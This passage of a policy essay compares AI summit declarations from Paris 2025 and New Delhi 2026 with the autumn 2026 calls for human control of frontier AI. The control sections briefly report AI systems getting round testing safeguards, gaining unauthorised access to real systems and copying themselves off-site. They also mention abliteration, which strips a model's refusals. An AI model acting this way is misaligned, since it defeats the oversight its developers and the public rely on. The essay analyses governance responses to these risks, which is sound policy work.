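The participants then list what they have done about these priorities. The most substantial item is a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, meant to support shared data, models, computing power and training. Its "founding members" launched it, so most signatories did not commit to funding or using it. The participants report that they discussed energy "at a Summit for the first time", and they welcome an observatory with the International Energy Agency to collect data on AI's energy use. On jobs, they recognise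 a need for better knowledge and point to a network of observatories. Much of this is useful research into problems that governments did not yet understand well, but it does not commit anyone to a policy.

The statement has a three-sentence paragraph on safety. The signatories first write that harnessing AI's benefits "depends on advancing Trust and Safety". They then "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. Finally, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" (roughly, whether people can rely on what they read and see) and to continue work on transparency. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement, and the signatories don't mention weapons or loss of control.

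According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), the Paris statement "builds on the work" of the two earlier declarations. The signatories do praise that work, but they do not mention thresholds for severe risk, although the ministers at Seoul had hoped to have proposals on them ready by the French summit. They also treat safety as a condition for enjoying AI's benefits, whereas the governments at Bletchley said they had to cooperate because the dangers crossed borders.

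Specialists disagreed about whether this was progress. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from an AI safety framing, although their title shows they weren't satisfied with the summit. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* described political momentum fading in the main hall while researchers at side events reported progress on managing AI risks.

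### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The Law Gazette reported that the American government did not give its reasons, though Vice-President JD Vance warned against over-cautious regulation in his summit speech. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity and diversity.

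The British government explained at the time why it did not sign, and repeated the explanation five months later in a letter from the minister Twycross (2025) to a member of the House of Lords. The letter said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but felt that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. On the day, Downing Street also said that the statement did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025).

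Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, as BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. This is understandable, because the government objected to what the statement left out. The text supports that objection. "Secure" occurs twice, both times in a string of adjectives, and "national security" does not occur at all. On governance, the statement offers little that is practical. The signatories "underline the need for a global reflection" and "take notes" of discussions elsewhere.

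RUSI read the refusal as a possible sign that Britain was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. The government's next step only partly fitted that reading. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on risks with security implications, according to Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains even less about governance and national security. Britain's stated reasons for refusing were accurate about the Paris Statement, but if it had applied them consistently, it would not have endorsed the New Delhi text either.

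### Welfare for all: the New Delhi Declaration

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said in December 2025 that India's officials had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" when they began planning their summit. They wanted to focus on what AI could do for human development, he said in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025).

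The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), opens with a Sanskrit motto that the ministry translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness of all". The participants draw their central claim from this motto: "AI's promise is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". On this view, AI that benefits only a few people falls short of its promise, though it may still have value. A second motto, "the world is one family", introduces the passage on access, where the participants want "all countries" to be able to develop and use AI "for the benefit of their citizens". Although the motto concerns people, the passage is about access for states, each of which would have to pass the benefits on.

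India organised the summit around three themes (people, planet and progress), which it called sutras, and seven pillars, which it called chakras. Each pillar has a short passage in the declaration and at least one voluntary initiative.

| Pillar | Main idea | Attached initiative | Operative verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Connectivity and AI resources should be affordable | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Take note |
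| Economic growth and social good | Wide adoption can drive development | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of working AI projects for others to copy | Take note |
| Secure and trusted AI | Security and robustness build trust | Trusted AI Commons, a shared set of tools and tests, with a guidance note | Recognise |
| Science | Researchers need better access to AI infrastructure | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Take note |
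| Access for social empowerment | AI can widen access to knowledge and services | A platform for exchanging practices | Take note |
| Human capital | People need AI skills and training | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook | Take note |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | AI should use less energy | Principles on resilient and efficient AI; an infrastructure playbook | Recognise; take note |

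None of the seven passages commits a government to adopting the initiative attached to it. The participants write "we will" only once, in the preamble, promising to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity "while respecting national sovereignty". A government could keep that promise by attending meetings. At the end, the participants look forward to turning their aspirations into "concrete actions".

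The attached initiatives had their own, much shorter lists of supporters. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, from an Indian think tank, says that 22 countries signed the charter on diffusion, while Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations. Even on the higher count, fewer than a third of the governments and organisations that noted the charter endorsed it. *India AI Summit* also says that 24 countries endorsed the reskilling principles, and that another 20 countries and UNICEF backed an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which the declaration does not mention. The shorter lists are probably a better guide to who intends to use these schemes.

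Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and India's Sarvam AI, made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Singh and colleagues summarise. They agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to strengthen tests of how well AI works in under-represented languages and cultures. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh, one of its lead organisers, had hoped that companies would share usage data with governments, according to Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. Published summaries give officials less information than the data itself. The New Delhi commitments also include no promise like the one companies made at Seoul to stop developing a model whose risks they could not reduce.

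### How the United States could endorse it

The Paris signatories used the kind of language that American officials reportedly disliked, such as "inclusive", "multilateral" and "diversity". They also referred to "human rights", "gender equality" and "market concentration". None of these terms appears in the New Delhi text. Singh and colleagues list "inclusion" as the subject of one of India's working groups for the summit, but the matching pillar in the declaration is titled "Access for Social Empowerment".

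The word "governance" is also missing. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", and that the United States still endorsed the declaration. The European Commission, by contrast, linked its endorsement to "strengthening global AI governance" in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026). Both could endorse the same text because it takes no position on global governance. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, concludes more hopefully that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even while it rejects binding rules and new international bodies.

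Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that American support showed "what kind of agenda it is: one that is AI-industry approved". Her inference is somewhat hasty, since China, Brazil and Cuba also endorsed the text and are unlikely to have done so to please American companies. But she was right that the declaration contains no demands on the industry, as the participants only recognise "industry-led voluntary measures".

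### Why the number of endorsers varies

India delayed the declaration's release by a day to collect as many signatories as it could. On 20 February its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the declaration had passed 70 signatories, compared with about 60 in Paris, and would probably pass 80 the next day, according to Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* quotes him as saying, "We are just trying to maximize the number."

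NDTV's *We Democratised AI* reported that 86 countries and two international organisations supported the text when it came out on 21 February. News agencies that counted only countries gave 86, while the Indian government counted all 88. The two organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor rural areas. After the early rise to 91, the foreign ministry's list reached 92, made up of 90 countries and the same two organisations. A comparison with the earlier lists shows that Colombia was the latest addition. Singh and colleagues give "ninety-two countries, the EU, and the International Fund for Agricultural Development", which seems to count the two organisations twice.

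The longer New Delhi list leaves out some of the Paris signatories. The number of African countries rose from seven to twelve, but Nigeria, South Africa and the African Union Commission are no longer on the list.

### The case for putting access first

Only the United States and China can build frontier models, as Transformer points out, and a few other countries play important parts in the supply chain. Governments such as those of Bolivia and the Gambia do not decide how carefully a company in California tests its next model, so a declaration about frontier safety gives them almost nothing to do. A declaration about access concerns choices they make every year about whether their hospitals, schools and courts use AI, if they can get it.

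In the CSIS interview, Krishnan described AI as a chance for poorer countries to "leapfrog", or skip a stage of development that richer countries went through. Many countries did this with telephones, building mobile networks without first installing landlines everywhere. A country with too few doctors could use AI to help the ones it has make better diagnoses. Krishnan's most specific example was a street vegetable seller. Banks struggle to judge whether such a person can repay a loan, but India's digital payment system records the seller's sales, and software could use those records to assess the risk cheaply.

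Singh and colleagues describe a tool from the company Adalat AI that Indian courts use and African courts are now trying out. The tool needs modest resources, and the countries share a common-law tradition, so one court system's experience is useful to another. The Global AI Impact Commons is meant to record such requirements in a standard form, so that officials can judge whether a project would work in their own country. Although Carnegie India helped build the Commons, its researchers warn that it needs permanent funding and should include projects that failed.

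Supporters also think there is a deadline. Krishnan called AI "probably the last opportunity" for countries of the Global South to "truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old", in a speech quoted by the Atlantic Council. Growth is easier for a country while most of its people are of working age, so if its workers get useful technology only after the population has aged, part of the gain is permanently lost.

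In a Paris summit speech published by the United Nations, its secretary-general, António Guterres, said AI's power "sits in the hands of a few" and warned of "a world of AI 'haves' and 'have-nots'".

These points support the stronger claim that countries share an interest in AI only if they share its benefits. Suppose a country has no access to advanced AI. It would still suffer if someone abroad used a model to make a pathogen, and its people could lose work to foreign competitors that use AI. Because it carries some of the risk and gets little in return, it might reasonably prefer that nobody built the technology. When the countries that build AI speak of a common interest in developing it safely, they are partly asking countries like this one to protect an investment that isn't theirs. On this view, access to the benefits would give those countries their own reason to want the development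 to go well, and would make it worthwhile for them to cooperate on the dangers.

Public opinion differs in the same direction. In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey cited in the CSIS interview, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 19 per cent of Indians. Krishnan thought this was partly because office jobs, which AI threatens most directly, make up a smaller part of India's economy. This difference in opinion suggests why a government answering to Indian voters would not choose frontier risk as its main subject.

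### What is cheap to share and what is not

The case is weaker on how the sharing would happen. Some AI resources can be copied at almost no cost. If Kenya reads about an Indian project, India still has the project. Other resources, such as chips, are scarce, because a chip in one country's data centre cannot also be in another's. Nearly everything attached to the New Delhi Declaration can be copied: playbooks, principles, repositories and networks. The participants recognise "the importance of enhancing the affordability of and access to AI resources", but name no sum of money or amount of computing power.

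Businesses pledged the money at New Delhi, which Vaishnaw put at more than $250 billion for infrastructure. Singh and colleagues list the largest pledges, including $110 billion over seven years from the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries and $100 billion by 2035 from another, Adani Enterprises. India has a huge market and companies rich enough to invest in it. The Gambia, which also endorsed the declaration, has neither. Private investment can therefore narrow the gap between India and the United States while widening the one between India and the poorest signatories.

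Countries that buy access also come to depend on the seller. According to Brookings, American officials at the summit promoted a programme to help partners build "sovereign" AI on American chips, cloud services and models. This may well be a good deal for a country that could not build its own. But Alanoca and Okolo argue that sovereignty becomes a marketing opportunity if governments run critical infrastructure on proprietary systems they cannot audit.

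AI can also harm people who benefit little from it. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that Indian data centres used 150 billion litres of water in 2025 and will use 358 billion by 2030. Most of the centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, all among the country's most water-stressed cities. Farmers and households that compete for that water would have reason to ask how "welfare for all" applies within a single country.

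### Did safety disappear?

CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, published a commentary arguing that the world of Bletchley had "vanished". Its plainest evidence is that the New Delhi Declaration "does not use 'risk' or 'safety' at all". The official text confirms this, and it doesn't contain "safe", "harm" or "danger" either. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety across the series and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 at Seoul, six in Paris and none at New Delhi. The references clearly declined, although the Paris figure matches the text only if "safe" counts as well as "safety".

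Some press coverage overstated the concern about AI risks in the declaration. In an article carried by Free Malaysia Today, AFP reported that the declaration "struck a cautious tone on AI safety risks", from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens, but the text mentions none of these dangers.

Brookings reads the same document differently and argues that safety "still played a part". The evidence is the passage where the participants call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" foundational to "building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". These words overlap with safety because, in ordinary technical use, a secure system resists attackers and a robust one keeps working properly in unusual conditions.

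But these qualities do not cover everything that worried the governments at Bletchley. A model that reliably helped its authorised user design a biological weapon would be secure and robust. "Trustworthy" could rule such a model out, but the participants do not define the word. The participants say they want these qualities because people who trust AI will use it more. On the dangers themselves, they write only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". A reader would not learn about the dangers of misuse or loss of control from this text.

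The relevant working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", as in the title of an official event, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), but the pillar in the declaration is called "Secure and Trusted AI". The change was probably deliberate. A revised draft dated 10 February, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already has the new heading and the same passage on security as the final text, so negotiators had settled both more than a week before the leaders met. The draft does not show who wanted the change.

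Safety was on the summit's programme in New Delhi, but governments did not sign up to it in the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented the latest international scientific report on AI safety there, according to Brookings. In Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, India's government publicised a session on safety coordination, which covered how developing countries could help set standards rather than simply accept them. The official list of results, IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, includes a document on AI and child safety. The companies' promise to strengthen testing in neglected languages may also help, because safeguards that work in English might fail in Tamil or Swahili.

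The organisers gave two replies that are hard to reconcile. After the summit, Vaishnaw told NDTV that "safety and trust were at the centrestage". That is hard to believe, because the declaration does not contain the word "safety", and it contradicts what Krishnan had said in December about moving away from safety. Abhishek Singh gave Transformer a more candid answer before the summit. He said that safety would "remain on the table" and that the organisers still recognised the risks, but that the conversation had moved on from Bletchley because "over the last two years, the worst has not come true".

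Two years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the chance of one were 5 per cent a year, two years would pass without one about nine times in ten. The models were also changing. Transformer reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had warned only a week earlier that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their latest systems. Singh's argument works better as a claim about priorities. A government with limited time and money may reasonably start with the clinic that has no doctor. That would justify giving the risks less space in the declaration, but not leaving them out, since a sentence acknowledging them would have taken nothing away from the clinic.

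People who had criticised Bletchley for neglecting present harms were not satisfied either. Amnesty International, which had joined the protest letter in 2023, said the New Delhi summit had failed to secure concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices" by governments and companies, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026). Amnesty cited predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare systems, and said voluntary pledges could not replace enforceable rules. The move away from frontier risk had not brought more attention to these problems. Bletchley's signatories had at least listed bias, privacy and accountability as urgent, while the New Delhi text contains none of those words.

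The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent campaigner for AI safety, was milder. He told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build binding law on them. Lucia Velasco blamed the summits' format. She told Transformer that an AI superpower had little incentive to discuss national security with countries far from the frontier. In her work on the summit series, she proposed two separate tracks. A small group of leading countries and companies would deal with the safety of advanced AI, and a larger group would work on using AI in the public interest. This would give each subject proper attention, but it would again exclude the countries with the least access to AI from discussions of its dangers, which is much of what they had objected to at Bletchley.

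## The view that the shared interest is human control: the calls of autumn 2026

The governments at New Delhi left loss of control out of their declaration. Seven months later, 22 leaders made it the main subject of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, a text of fewer than 250 words. Seven weeks after that, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call, which turns some of the leaders' requests into promises. Both texts rest on the view that people everywhere share a need to stay in charge of the technology.

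### From red lines to Évian

Campaigners had already asked governments for red lines, meaning things that AI must never do or be used for. More than 200 people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch in September 2025. They warned that many experts expected "meaningful human control" to become increasingly difficult, and they wanted governments to reach a consensus by the end of 2026. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French AI safety group CeSIA, said that nations "must at least agree on what AI must never do" (holo.mg, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, is among the signatories (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Individual Signatories*). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, also joined some 400 scientists in calling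 for an international regulator (Nichols, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Neither of the autumn 2026 texts lists any red lines.

On 17 June 2026, heads of state and government met the heads of AI laboratories at the G7 summit in Évian. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) presents the November meeting in Paris as a continuation of that meeting. The Paris Call also lists Évian among the efforts that prepared the way for it. It cites the companies' commitments for Seoul but only a "meeting" for Évian, so the main result of Évian may have been the contact between leaders and laboratories.

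In mid-September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, told the news agency NTB why he thought governments had to act. He said they would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), which carried the interview, adds that Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development the week before. Støre was already in close contact with colleagues abroad, and on 21 September he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control.

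### What the 22 leaders asked for

The leaders base their case on what has already happened. "Recently we have seen capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards," they write, adding that systems have exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Earlier, the governments at Bletchley had written of a "potential" for harm, and the ministers at Seoul had written about what a model might be able or inclined to do.

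The leaders name no company, model or date. They probably had in mind the kind of incident that Nichols mentions, in which rogue AI agents tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. Such incidents are serious but fall short of full loss of control. Nothing in the Call suggests that people were unable to stop the systems once they noticed.

The central sentence is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." The leaders don't define these terms, but a natural reading is that direction means deciding what a system is for, oversight means seeing what it does, and control means being able to correct or stop it. A company can have one without the others. For example, its engineers may be able to switch a model off but unable to tell when they should.

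"Remain" implies that AI is under human control now, which is slightly at odds with the incidents mentioned a few lines earlier. The leaders don't specify who must keep AI under control, or which humans should have that control. They add only that AI must be developed and used "in line with international law". They make no exception for military systems, whereas the Paris Statement of 2025 covered only civil uses.

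The leaders first ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. "Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, since a company can later drop a rule it makes for itself. A government can make a test compulsory for everyone, and the leaders may have meant to hint at future laws, but they promise none. Testing before release also does nothing about harm a model causes while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

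The leaders then ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They want countries "across all regions" to have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. Access was already a concern in Paris and New Delhi, and the leaders apply that concern to safety. A country that cannot test a model, or get someone it trusts to do so, has to take the word of a foreign company or government. The leaders also want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits.

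The most ambitious request is to UN member states, although they are only asked to "explore" creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification (checking that states and companies keep their promises) and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model becomes a matter for governments. Suppose states chose a model's ability to copy itself to outside computers without human help. They would need to agree on a test, and someone would have to run it on new models and report the results. When a model passed, the institution would call the states together. The leaders don't propose what the states should do next, and the power to call a meeting is modest. But governments would already have agreed on when a situation is serious enough to meet, which they might otherwise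 argue about during a crisis.

At Seoul, companies had agreed to set risk thresholds, which take a developer's safeguards into account, so a model with dangerous abilities could stay below the threshold if its safeguards were good enough. A capability threshold depends only on what the model can do, so a developer would find it harder to argue that its model hadn't crossed it.

The launch list published by the President of the Republic of Finland includes Stubb, Prime Minister Petteri Orpo of Finland, Støre, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The other signatories came from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

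The day after the launch, Stanciuc reported that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put France's absence in its headline. France, Japan and the United Kingdom later signed the Paris Call.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

The Paris Call opens with a "shared interest" in building advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". The signatories say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". Human control therefore matters partly because it lets people use AI more widely, much as security and trust did at New Delhi. Unlike the New Delhi participants, the Paris signatories name loss of control as a danger and assign particular tasks to companies and governments.

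| Subject | Who is bound | Operative words | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation and risk management | Governments, researchers and developers | Are committed to establishing | No deadline |
| Publication of evaluation findings | All signatories | Agree to publish | "Non-sensitive" findings only |
| Compliance with safety standards | All signatories | Commit to ensure | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
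| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Commit to disclose | No set format or timing |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | Commit to support | Where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | Commit to implement | Operations "within their control" |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | Recognise the need | No particular rule |
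| Incident reporting | All signatories | Recognise the value | No duty to report a given incident |
| Whistleblower channels | Governments | Commit to offer | Concerns about "systemic risks", on reasonable grounds |

The common framework is meant to address dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It should also address models that grow more autonomous or pursue aims their developers did not intend. The signatories want it to build on existing frameworks, and they recognise that an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI could help make results comparable across regions.

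Publishing findings in a standard format is also meant to make them comparable. Suppose one company reports that its model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests, and another reports 95 per cent. If each company wrote its own requests, a reader can't tell which model is safer. A shared public repository could help by including test methods as well as results. But the signatories don't define "non-sensitive", and a finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen could easily be classified as sensitive even though it is important for the public to know.

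Two passages on outside evaluation are hard to reconcile. All the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous national standards, accompanied by "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but developers promise to support independent evaluators only where appropriate. A company that wanted to refuse an evaluator would no doubt cite the second passage. Under the first, a company has nothing to comply with if its government hasn't set or recognised any standards. The signatories also don't specify whose standards apply when a company trains a model in one country and sells it in another.

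The promise of shutdown mechanisms covers training and internal use, which the leaders left out in September. A developer should be able to stop a model that misbehaves in the laboratory, months before its release. The developers give "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a mechanism that only restricts a model might be enough. They promise to have the mechanisms but have not agreed on when to use them.

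The words "within their control" make sense for signatories such as Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which release the weights of some of their models and cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. But the words also exclude a model that has copied itself onto someone else's computers, one of the cases that worried the ministers at Seoul.

Developers also "acknowledge" the risk from abliteration, a technique that alters a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They want to address the risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight models, but they don't promise any specific measures. They go slightly further on their own management, committing to work on a governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight.

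Governments make a weak promise on liability for damage. They recognise the need for laws that "clarify responsibilities and accountability" when AI causes large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. They want to protect the people affected and give companies "legal certainty". The signatories don't choose between a law that makes developers pay for all the damage and one that caps what victims can claim, though either would provide clarity.

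The passage on incidents begins by saying that governments, researchers and developers are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and they call rapid alerts essential. But in the detailed wording, they only recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents, sharing timely information about serious cyber and "AI control" incidents, and "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A company that kept quiet about a model's escape from its test environment would be acting against the spirit of this passage, but it would be hard to identify a specific sentence it had broken.

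The whistleblower promise is much easier to check. Governments commit to provide secure, confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of legal or professional retaliation. To keep this promise, a government must also stop employers from punishing people who use the channels, which in many countries would need legislation. The channels could also make the other promises more effective, since an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has ignored a failed test.

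### Who signed and who stayed out

The lists of Paris signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada published a list on 9 November with six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and a note that it was still being updated. The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the civil society groups and Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. According to the Élysée, the leaders of those three countries had taken part in the meeting, so they probably signed shortly after the first list came out. Sakana AI also took part, and it is unclear why the Dutch list omits it.

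The missing groups matter because several promises are made in the name of "policy makers, researchers and developers". The Dutch list of signatories includes no research organisation. Four groups on the Canadian list might count as research organisations: Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri.

The texts also differ by one word. In the version the Élysée published, the participants agree that results are urgently needed in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits "verification", perhaps because it follows an earlier draft. The word appears only in a summary of the day's discussions, so neither version commits anyone to verification.

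The small number of governments reflects the guest list more than reluctance to sign. Leaders from eight other countries joined the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and all eight countries are on the Dutch list. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both autumn texts. Germany, Kenya, Singapore and most of the other September signatories do not appear among the participants in Paris.

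The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but his government did not sign. Stanciuc reported that China, Google and Meta had not signed either. No Chinese company appears on either list, although Zhipu.ai had joined the Seoul commitments, as had Google and Meta. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign, so the Paris promises still cover some of the most important American developers. But those companies promised to follow standards set or recognised by national authorities, and the US government did not promise to set any.

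Britain may try to bring in the absent powers. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the British presidency of the G20, whose members include the United States, China and India. After the Paris meeting, the British government planned to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Norway will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs a smaller forum, Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation, in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

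### The case for putting control first

People can share an interest in human control while disagreeing about almost everything else. Someone who wants AI to cure diseases needs systems that do what people intend, and so does a general who wants AI to win wars. A government that fears its rival's AI has little to gain if that AI stops obeying anyone. This may be why even the United States and China have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. States can agree that someone should be able to stop a system that goes wrong without first settling how to divide AI's benefits or trusting one another's motives.

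Control also differs from the other things people want from AI, because they need it to correct their other mistakes. A later parliament can repeal a bad copyright law, and a regulator can order a bank to replace lending software that discriminates against a neighbourhood. Both remedies depend on the systems involved still responding to people. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely may still want to guard against it first, since it could make other harms permanent.

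The incidents of 2026 help this argument. Before the New Delhi summit, Abhishek Singh could defend a change of subject by saying that the worst had not come true. By September, the leaders could point to AI systems that had got round safeguards and entered real-world systems. One would expect such events on the way to a loss of control, but also if advanced AI were simply software with faults that its makers could find and fix, so the incidents don't show how large the danger is. Testing, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms would be useful in either case.

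Støre also points out, in his comparison with arms makers, that some of the warnings come from the people who build the systems. *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Companies rarely volunteer that their product could do so much harm. A sceptic can reply that talk of enormous power is also good advertising, and that large companies cope with regulation more easily than small ones. Both texts support independent evaluation, which is a reasonable response to that suspicion because it would let outsiders check what the companies claim.

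It is less clear who should have control. A model is under human control even if it carries out every order of a repressive government or can be directed only by the board of a single company. The September leaders anticipated part of this problem when they referred to international law and to the gap between countries. But a world in which three companies kept perfect control of the most powerful systems could still satisfy their central sentence.

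The Paris signatories want AI to be widely available and also want developers to be able to shut it down. But if a country's hospitals and power grid depend on one model, the developer may not dare to shut it down, even with a working off-switch. The two aims are compatible only if the people who rely on a model have a backup, which the signatories don't mention.

### CeSIA's criticism of the Paris Call

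CeSIA's complaint that the Paris Call is too weak is consistent with its earlier positions. CeSIA's director had announced the appeal for red lines, and the group had dismissed the New Delhi Declaration as "zero constraint" in the title of a newsletter, *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*.

The signatories of the Paris Call appoint nobody to check whether they keep their promises, and they agree on no consequences for breaking them. Nichols also found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the United States and China.

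The lack of shared limits on risk, which Stanciuc notes, may be more serious. The Paris Call does not use the word "threshold", although it was central to the Seoul commitments and the September leaders had used it too. Developers have promised an off-switch but have not agreed on when they must use it. A company could therefore keep every promise in the Call and still train a model that most other signatories considered too dangerous.

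Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI also joined the Seoul commitments, so some limits exist outside the text, but each company chooses its own thresholds. Shared thresholds would stop a company from gaining an advantage over its competitors by choosing a looser limit.

Macron argued publicly for the Paris Call on the day of the meeting, though he was not answering CeSIA. He wrote that everyone had made commitments on three priorities, which Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists as independent public assessments, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. He wanted each participant's commitment to guarantee safety, which will not persuade anyone who doubts that voluntary commitments can do so. His summary also overstated what was agreed, because developers accept independent evaluation only where appropriate, sensitive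 findings can stay private, and the United States took part without signing.

A better answer to CeSIA is that enforcement is supposed to come from national law. The signatories promise to comply with standards "under the oversight" of national authorities, and they agree on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework. If the nine governments wrote the common framework into their own laws, which can impose fines on companies, the Paris Call's lack of penalties would matter much less. They set no date for doing so, which makes it hard to tell whether a government that has not yet acted is moving slowly or has broken its promise.

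## The view that interests are national first: US–China understandings and US-led pacts

The United States took part in the Paris meeting of November 2026 but did not sign the Paris Call. Within two weeks it had signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI technology and supply chains, and had reached an understanding with China about AI in war. These choices reflect the view that a government answers first to its own country. On this view, states have a common interest only where their national interests overlap, and an agreement should cover only that overlap.

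### The American case against global rules

Vice-President JD Vance set out much of this argument at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States declined to sign the Paris Statement. He said that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that the United States meant to keep its lead. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), which Sandia National Laboratories published two months later, took his remarks as a sign that Washington might move away from making rules with many other states.

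President Trump was blunter at the leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He said the United States opposed, and would not allow, regulation that would "control and stifle" AI.

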